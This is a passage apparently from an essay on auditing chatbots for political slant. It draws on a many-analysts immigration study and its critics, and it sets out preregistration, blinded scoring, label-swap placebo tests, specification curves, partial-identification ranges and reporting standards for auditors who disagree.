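The Post and its critic were only two auditors. In a much larger experiment, Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same survey data and asked them all whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The teams first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then extended it as they saw fit. They produced 1,253 statistical models, with estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and no two teams got the same set of numbers.

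Before the analysis began, the organizers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the answers to classify 31 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration, with the rest in between. Anti-immigration teams found a statistically significant negative effect in 11.9 percent of their models, compared with 2.8 percent for pro-immigration teams.

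The two groups' average estimates were close, at −0.019 and 0.014. The gap grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size. A change that large would move a team's estimate from the 16th percentile of all the adjusted estimates to the 63rd. Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of the gap to combinations of five design choices, including whether a team measured immigration by the share of foreign-born residents or by net migration per year, and whether it used the 2016 survey.

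In their original article, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. Their main analysis held the design choices constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that this conceals the effect of politics, because politics works through those choices. Someone comparing AI audits could make the same mistake. If conservative auditors tend to write angrier liberal prompts, a comparison limited to audits with equally angry prompts would make the auditors' politics look irrelevant.

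Borjas and Breznau also produced a specification curve, which shows how a result changes across all the defensible ways of running the analysis. They ran 883 versions of their own analysis, and the effect of ideology was significant at the 10 percent level in 88.2 percent of them.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but rejected the conclusion. Their main objection concerns the adjustment for academic discipline, which gives each category of team its own baseline. If a category contains only one team, the baseline fits that team exactly, so the team cannot affect the estimated link between ideology and results. They say that four teams effectively dropped out this way, along with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. The effect was no longer statistically significant when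 they corrected what they call a coding error, and also when they used the outcome measure and weights from an earlier paper on the same data.

Borjas and Breznau's critics also ran many versions of the analysis. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that takes the critics' side, quotes their finding that ideology had no significant effect in 81 of 84 models. The exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. The post also quotes the critics' warning that a link that appears only after an adjustment often means the model is wrong, unless theory justifies the adjustment. Borjas and Breznau adjust for discipline because disciplines differ in their methods and may differ in their politics. The critics reply that this doesn't explain why discipline would hide the effect.

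Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call the charge of a coding error "simply false" and see no reason to correct their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, have rechecked more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, which suggests a different kind of bias. It might also mean that the critics choose studies they already suspect.

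The two sides got opposite answers from the same experiment because each decided which models were defensible. Borjas and Breznau's 883 versions combine options from their own analyses, while the 81 models without an effect leave out the choices that Auspurg and Brüderl consider mistaken. Counting models can't show which side is right, since every model reuses the same 71 teams.

The experiment is strong evidence that researchers with the same data and question can reach opposite results, but much weaker evidence that their politics caused the difference. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and political views were not randomly assigned. Some researchers may also have hidden their views because they knew the organizers would see their answers. Borjas and Breznau call their own evidence exploratory. A commenter on the blog post added that it isn't clear which result a supporter of immigration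 would want, since some libertarians favor immigration partly because they expect it to reduce support for welfare.

An audit team can't assume that its result is reliable just because its members are fair-minded. Even if politics had no effect on the 71 teams, a reader who saw only one team's analysis couldn't have known how widely the others differed.

### Checks before the first prompt

Preregistration is the easiest check. The auditor publishes a dated list of the questions, prompts, scoring rules and exclusions before collecting any replies. Readers can then see whether the auditor made a choice, such as the 30 percent filter, before or after the results came in.

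Preregistration restrains an AI auditor less than it does a survey researcher. An auditor can easily query a chatbot in private, find out which prompts give the desired result, and then register those prompts. Auditors can make this harder by registering the plan before drawing the final questions at random from a large public list. They can also commit to testing a model that the company hasn't released yet.

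Before they see any replies, auditors should also record their politics, their opinion of the company and the result they expect. Borjas and Breznau could study ideology only because the organizers had asked about it in advance. A specific prediction, such as "Between 20 and 40 percent of GPT-5.5's answers will give only left-leaning arguments", is more informative than a party label because readers can see afterward whether the result surprised the auditor. Auditors may be less candid if colleagues will read their answers, so someone outside the team could hold the records until publication. None of this information should appear in the prompts, since models infer who is asking and may adjust their answers.

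Having people from both parties nominate items, as in an adversarial collaboration, could have prevented much of the argument about fringe questions. Each side should also write its own position for every item. Few Republicans would have chosen military conquest as the conservative position, or described their view of college courses as the alternative to academic freedom.

### Blinding the scorers and swapping the labels

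Scorers should not know which model wrote an answer or, where possible, which party a position belongs to. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments that show why. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript whose versions differed only in whether student activists turned out better or worse off than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated it higher when the activists were better off. In the other, Norwegian researchers rated the same study design higher when its conclusion suited left-liberal views. Both experiments assigned the conclusions at random, so they are stronger evidence that politics can affect judgments of research than the 71 teams' results are that politics can affect estimates.

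Blinding is rarely complete, because a scorer can often recognize a conservative argument without a label, and a 30-word answer is easy to tell from a 300-word one. The auditor can ask scorers to guess which model wrote each answer and report how often they were right. Outsiders can also rate the audit's design without seeing its results, as researchers in the 71-team experiment did for each other's models.

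A placebo test applies the same procedure where it should find no effect. An auditor can run one by swapping the political labels on the scoring sheet. Suppose the sheet calls position A left-leaning and position B right-leaning, and the scorers mark 60 of 100 answers as giving only position A. A second group then scores the same answers with the labels swapped. The answers and positions haven't changed, so this group should also mark about 60. If it marks only 40, the labels probably influenced the scoring.

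Swapping can also expose a flaw in a prompt. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* discusses an early paper that found ChatGPT had liberal views. Colin Fraser noticed that the finding depended on whether the prompt asked first about the average Democrat or the average Republican. When he reversed the order, ChatGPT agreed with Republicans most of the time.

An auditor can also have a computer swap the left and right labels at random to see how large a tilt chance could produce. For each question on which a model took only one side, the computer chooses which side to call left, with equal odds. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 took only the left's side 24 times and only the right's once. Random labels would produce a split that uneven less than twice in a million tries. Claude gave 13 left-only answers and no right-only ones, a split that random labels would match about once in 4,000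 tries.

Grok's split was 12 to 10, and random labels would produce a split at least that uneven 83 percent of the time. Gemini's was 2 to 0, and random labels would produce a split that uneven half the time. The Post's counts are hardly evidence that either chatbot leans, although Mediaite reported that all the chatbots leaned left. This calculation treats the questions as independent and doesn't test whether the Post assigned the right positions to each party.

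### Drawing the specification curve

To draw a specification curve, an auditor lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination, and sorts the results from lowest to highest with the choices beside them. The Post's result and six from the reanalysis make a partial curve for GPT-5.5, with Claude's figures for comparison:

| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Instructions | Questions | Which answers count |
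|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8 percent | 0 percent | None | Filtered | Only left-leaning arguments |
| 21.1 percent | 0 percent | None | Filtered | No substantial consideration of the right |
| 34.0 percent | 9.3 percent | None | All 30 | Only left-leaning arguments |
| 62.0 percent | 16.7 percent | The Post's, without the word limit | All 30 | Only left-leaning arguments |
| 67.4 percent | 15.8 percent | None | Filtered | Left of center overall |
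| 72.6 percent | 29.5 percent | None | Filtered | Any preference for the left |
| 80.0 percent | 43.3 percent | The Post's | All 30 | Only left-leaning arguments |

GPT-5.5's figure ranges from 16 to 80 percent, so neither the Post's number nor the critic's lowest one is a good summary by itself. The comparison between the models is more stable, because GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude in every row.

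The scoring rule matters about as much as the instructions, so an argument that addresses only the word limit is incomplete. For the same GPT-5.5 answers, the figure is 15.8 percent if an answer counts only when it leaves out the right entirely, and 72.6 percent if any preference for the left counts.

The table is far from a full curve, since it contains only seven of the 24 possible combinations of three sets of instructions, two sets of questions and four scoring rules. One missing combination is the Post's instructions with the filtered questions, which would show how much the fringe questions alone contributed to the 80 percent. The critic removed the instructions first and then the fringe questions, and the filter might seem more or less important in the opposite order.

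Filling the gaps would take little work. Only changing the instructions requires new replies, and five answers to each of the 30 questions under three sets of instructions would come to 450 replies per model. The auditor could get the other combinations by dropping questions or rescoring the same replies.

Deciding which options belong on the list is harder. If one side chooses them all, the result may be another pair of contradictory curves, as with the 71 teams. Each side should therefore list the options it considers defensible before anyone sees the results, and the auditor should run them all and mark who proposed each one. A slant that appears under both lists is hard to dismiss. If it appears under only one, the auditor can look for the choice that causes the difference and ask each side to defend its version of that choice.

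The share of versions that show a slant depends on which versions the auditor includes, so it is not the probability that the slant is real. An auditor could add 20 slightly different prompts that set no word limit, which would make low figures look typical. Grouping similar versions makes this padding easier to see.

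## Reporting a finding when the auditors still disagree

An audit team can still disagree about how to label some answers after blinding its scorers and running every defensible version of its analysis. It can then publish one score, a separate score for each auditor, or a range.

### One audit, three ways to report it

Suppose two auditors label a chatbot's answers to 100 items as left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced. They agree that 25 answers lean left, 15 lean right and 30 are balanced. Auditor A calls the other 30 left-leaning, while auditor B calls them accurate and balanced. The net leftward slant is the percentage of answers that lean left minus the percentage that lean right. It is 25 + 30 − 15 = 40 points by A's labels and 25 − 15 = 10 points by B's.

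To get one score by voting, the team needs a third auditor to break ties. The score will be 40 if she always sides with A and 10 if she always sides with B, so it depends on her opinion of the 30 disputed answers. Averaging the two scores gives 25, which neither A nor B believes. The engineer Granger Morgan, who has run many surveys of experts on climate and energy, warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that a combined judgment may not represent anyone's view when experts think about the problem very differently. He prefers to show the range.

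Reporting separate scores of 40 and 10 is more honest, but readers can pick the one they like. Totals can also hide a dispute. If A had called 15 of the disputed answers left-leaning and B had called only the other 15 left-leaning, both would have reported a slant of 25 points while disagreeing about 30 answers.

To calculate the low end of the range, the team takes the label for each item that least favors a finding of leftward slant and adds these up. It adds up the labels that most favor that finding to get the high end. The range is 10 to 40 points in both the original audit and the version where both auditors' totals are 25.

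### Manski's partial identification

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied since the 1980s what researchers can conclude when some of their data are missing. His approach, called partial identification, is to report every value that fits the data and a set of believable assumptions, even if that leaves a range. He reviews it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

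Suppose 80 percent of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and 60 percent of those say yes, which is 48 percent of the whole sample. If everyone who didn't answer would have said no, the true share of yes answers is 48 percent, and if they would all have said yes, it is 68 percent. The range is as wide as the share of missing answers, and surveying more people won't narrow it if one in five still doesn't answer.

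Researchers often avoid reporting the range by assuming that the missing people resemble the others, which here gives 60 percent. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside a perfectly run experiment. An audit team makes the same assumption if it drops the disputed items and reports the slant on the rest, which would be 10 out of 70, or 14 points. But the disputed items are probably the most politically charged, so there is little reason to expect them to resemble the others.

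The range of 10 to 40 also rests on an assumption, namely that at least one auditor is right about each item. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. This assumption seems reasonable, because neither auditor thinks any of the 30 answers leans right. But if A and B share a blind spot, the range is too narrow. If any disputed answer could lean right, the range would run from 20 points right to 40 points left.

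Manski also argues that weak assumptions can create a "domain of consensus" among people who disagree about stronger ones. In this audit, A and B can both agree that the chatbot's answers to these items leaned left by at least 10 points, though they disagree about the size of the slant.

A small change in the agreed items can remove even that consensus. In a second audit, 18 of the agreed answers lean left, 22 lean right and 30 are balanced, and the auditors still disagree about the other 30.

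| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 40 left | 26 left |
| Auditor B | 10 left | 4 right |
| Average | 25 left | 11 left |
| Range | 10 left to 40 left | 4 right to 26 left |

The auditors of the second chatbot disagree about which way it leans. A reader who saw only the averages would miss this and think that both chatbots lean left, the second less than the first.

These ranges reflect only the dispute over labels, not sampling error. If the 100 items are a random sample from a longer list, B's 10-point result has a margin of error of about 12 points, so by B's labels the chatbot might not lean left on the full list. Allowing for sampling error under both standards widens the first range to about −2 to 54. With 1,000 items and the same percentages, it would be about 6 to 45. The larger sample reduces sampling error but not the 30-point gap between the two standards.

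### Whether readers will accept a range

A common objection to reporting a range is that people want a single number. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him 30 years earlier that a client needs a single figure and can't use a bound. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but later decided that it gave values too large to be useful. Manski suggests that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, publish a low and a high figure, and keep a single figure between them if the law requires one. An audit team could do the same if it explained how it chose the figure in between.

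Auditors may also worry that giving a range will make them look unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read an estimate of British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when the text gave only the estimate and 4.31 when it added a numerical range, which was not a statistically significant difference. Trust fell to 3.51 when the text said only that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Auditors who disagree will therefore probably keep more of their readers' trust by reporting "between 10 and 40 points" than by reporting that "the exact slant is uncertain."

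The experiments are inconclusive for audits because the unemployment range extended only about 5 percent on either side of the estimate, and nobody told participants that the statisticians disagreed. Still, participants' prior beliefs about a topic did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty, which is encouraging for reports on divisive subjects.

### What an averaged label throws away

Researchers who build datasets for language models face the same choice on a larger scale. They usually ask several people to label each text and keep the majority's label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on alternatives to this practice. One alternative, "perspectivism", treats differences between annotators as information instead of error. Federico Cabitza and colleagues formalized it in 2023.

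Suppose six of ten raters call an answer slanted and four call it fair. The four may all belong to one party, the answer may be ambiguous, the instructions may be unclear, or some raters may have been careless. The remedies differ, and an auditor who keeps only the label "slanted" can't tell which one to use. Collecting more ratings may not settle the disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreement persisted as the number of ratings grew.

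Careless labeling is common enough to check for. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25 percent of the time. Auditors A and B could relabel their disputed items a few weeks later without seeing their earlier labels. If A changes 10 of the 30 to "balanced", part of the dispute came from inconsistent labeling.

Politics explains some disagreements but not all. *MBIC* (2021), a dataset of sentences from news articles, asked people whether each sentence was biased. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.21, and 149 sentences got no label because neither answer had a majority. People with similar politics agreed more, especially liberals. A dataset builder could therefore get more consistent labels by hiring only liberals, but that wouldn't make the labels fairer. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), by contrast, party affiliation had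 only a slight effect on how Americans labeled sentences. Some of the most disputed sentences were hard to label because their meaning depended on who was speaking.

Making each rater choose one label also loses information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to choose which of five commercial models should judge whether texts were toxic. The usual method, which checks each judge against one "correct" label per text, picked a judge that did 34 percent worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels. The paper proposes letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable.

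This could narrow the range in the 100-item audit. Suppose B considers "balanced" the best label for all 30 disputed answers but accepts "left-leaning" as reasonable for ten of them. If the team has agreed to use any label that both auditors accept, those ten answers are labeled left-leaning and the range shrinks to 20 to 40 points.

Publishing each person's labels also lets readers try a different panel. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes "jury learning", a technique that predicts how juries of different composition would judge the same text. Readers of an audit can do a simpler version by recalculating its result with more conservatives, fewer academics or no centrists.

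### What the report should contain

Existing reporting standards cover much of what a political audit needs. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, identify reproducibility, accessibility and accountability as the main problems in how developers and researchers report AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, aims to give outsiders enough detail to assess a result for themselves. For a political audit, that means publishing:

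- every item, the chatbot's full answer and each auditor's label;
- the definition of slant that the auditors applied;
- the disputed items in a separate table, with each side's reasons;
- the auditors' politics, their opinion of the company and the results they expected, as they recorded them before the test;
- who paid for the audit, and whether the company could edit, delay or block the report;
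- the exact model version, the test dates, the system prompt and settings such as memory and length limits;
- any earlier runs that the auditors left out;
- dissents, in the dissenters' own words.

The definition matters because two auditors can use the same word for different things. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans rated news articles from a set of 300 for four kinds of bias, using randomly assigned definitions. On a six-point scale, average ratings of "linguistic bias" were 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. For political bias, the largest difference between definitions was 0.19 points for human raters and 0.76 for GPT-4o. A team that uses LLM judges should therefore publish the exact definition it gave them.

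The model version matters because a company may release a different model from the one the auditors tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends stating whether the two differ, and whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a company commissioned five audits and published the most flattering one.

### How buyers and journalists should read it

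A government buyer should decide how much slant it will accept before opening the report. M-26-04 sets no passing score, so each agency would have to choose its own. If an agency accepts up to 15 points in either direction, the chatbot in the first audit passes by B's labels and fails by A's. The agency then has to read the 30 disputed answers, or adopt one auditor's standard and explain why. It could ignore the dispute if its limit were 5 points, because the chatbot would fail by both sets of labels, or 45 points, because it would pass by both.

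Auditors can agree that two products aren't tied even when the products' ranges overlap. Suppose a rival chatbot scores 55 points left by A's labels and 20 by B's. Its range overlaps with the first chatbot's, but both auditors place the rival further left, A by 15 points and B by 10. The four LLM judges in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* also agreed on a ranking. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average size of the bias ratings was 0.04 points higher for Grokipedia than for Wikipedia when Grok was the judge and 0.24 higher when Claude was.

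A journalist could accurately write of the first audit, "Auditors agree chatbot leaned left in test but dispute how much." The report would not support "Chatbot has 40-point liberal slant" or "Chatbot's slant is small", because each adopts one auditor's labels without mentioning the other's. Nor would it support "Chatbot is politically biased", since the audit measured only slant.

For the second audit, the accurate headline is "Auditors split on which way chatbot leans." "Audit finds chatbot neutral" would be wrong, because the range includes 26 points left as well as zero. A journalist also shouldn't report the midpoint, 11 points left, as the most likely value, because the audit gives no reason to favor it over the rest of the range. Manski calls premature or exaggerated reporting of research "media overreach", and Mediaite's "huge liberal bias" headline about the Washington Post's test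 is arguably an example.

### When an auditor disputes everything

A dishonest auditor can easily manipulate a range by inventing disagreements. Suppose B wants to protect the company in the first audit and relabels as balanced the 25 answers that both auditors had called left-leaning. The number of disputed answers rises from 30 to 55, and the range now runs from 15 points right to 40 points left. The direction of the slant now looks uncertain, though B has found no new evidence. A critic of the company could extend the range further left by disputing the 15 right-leaning answers.

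The team can require a written reason for every disputed label and a test that could prove the label wrong. If one auditor says that an answer leans left because it omits a main conservative argument, the team can ask conservatives who haven't seen the answer to list their main arguments. If hardly any of them mention the omitted argument, the label fails the test. If another auditor defends an answer as accurate, experts from both parties can check its claims.

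When auditors disagree about values, the team needs to test whether each auditor applies their own rule consistently. Suppose an answer on gun control gives three arguments for stricter laws and only one against, and B calls it balanced because all four are accurate. The team can later show B, among other items, an answer with three accurate arguments against stricter laws and one for. If B calls that answer right-leaning, B is applying the rule to only one side, and the original label fails the test.

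Labels that fail go into an appendix and no longer affect the main range. If 20 of B's 25 new labels failed, the range would be 5 to 40 points left, and the auditors would again agree on the direction. The team should agree on these rules before labeling anything, and an arbiter trusted by both sides should judge the tests. The team should also publish how many disputes each auditor raised and how many were upheld, since losing 20 out of 25 would be hard to attribute to chance.

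An auditor could still pass every test by consistently applying a standard that few people share, such as treating any answer without a false statement as balanced. No formula can separate an unusual standard from an unreasonable one. Morgan, who tries to cover the range of "responsible" expert judgment in his surveys, chooses the experts using his own judgment and his reading of the literature. An audit team can at least report the range of results with and without the unusual standard and publish the auditor's defense of it, so that readers can decide whether to take that standard seriously.
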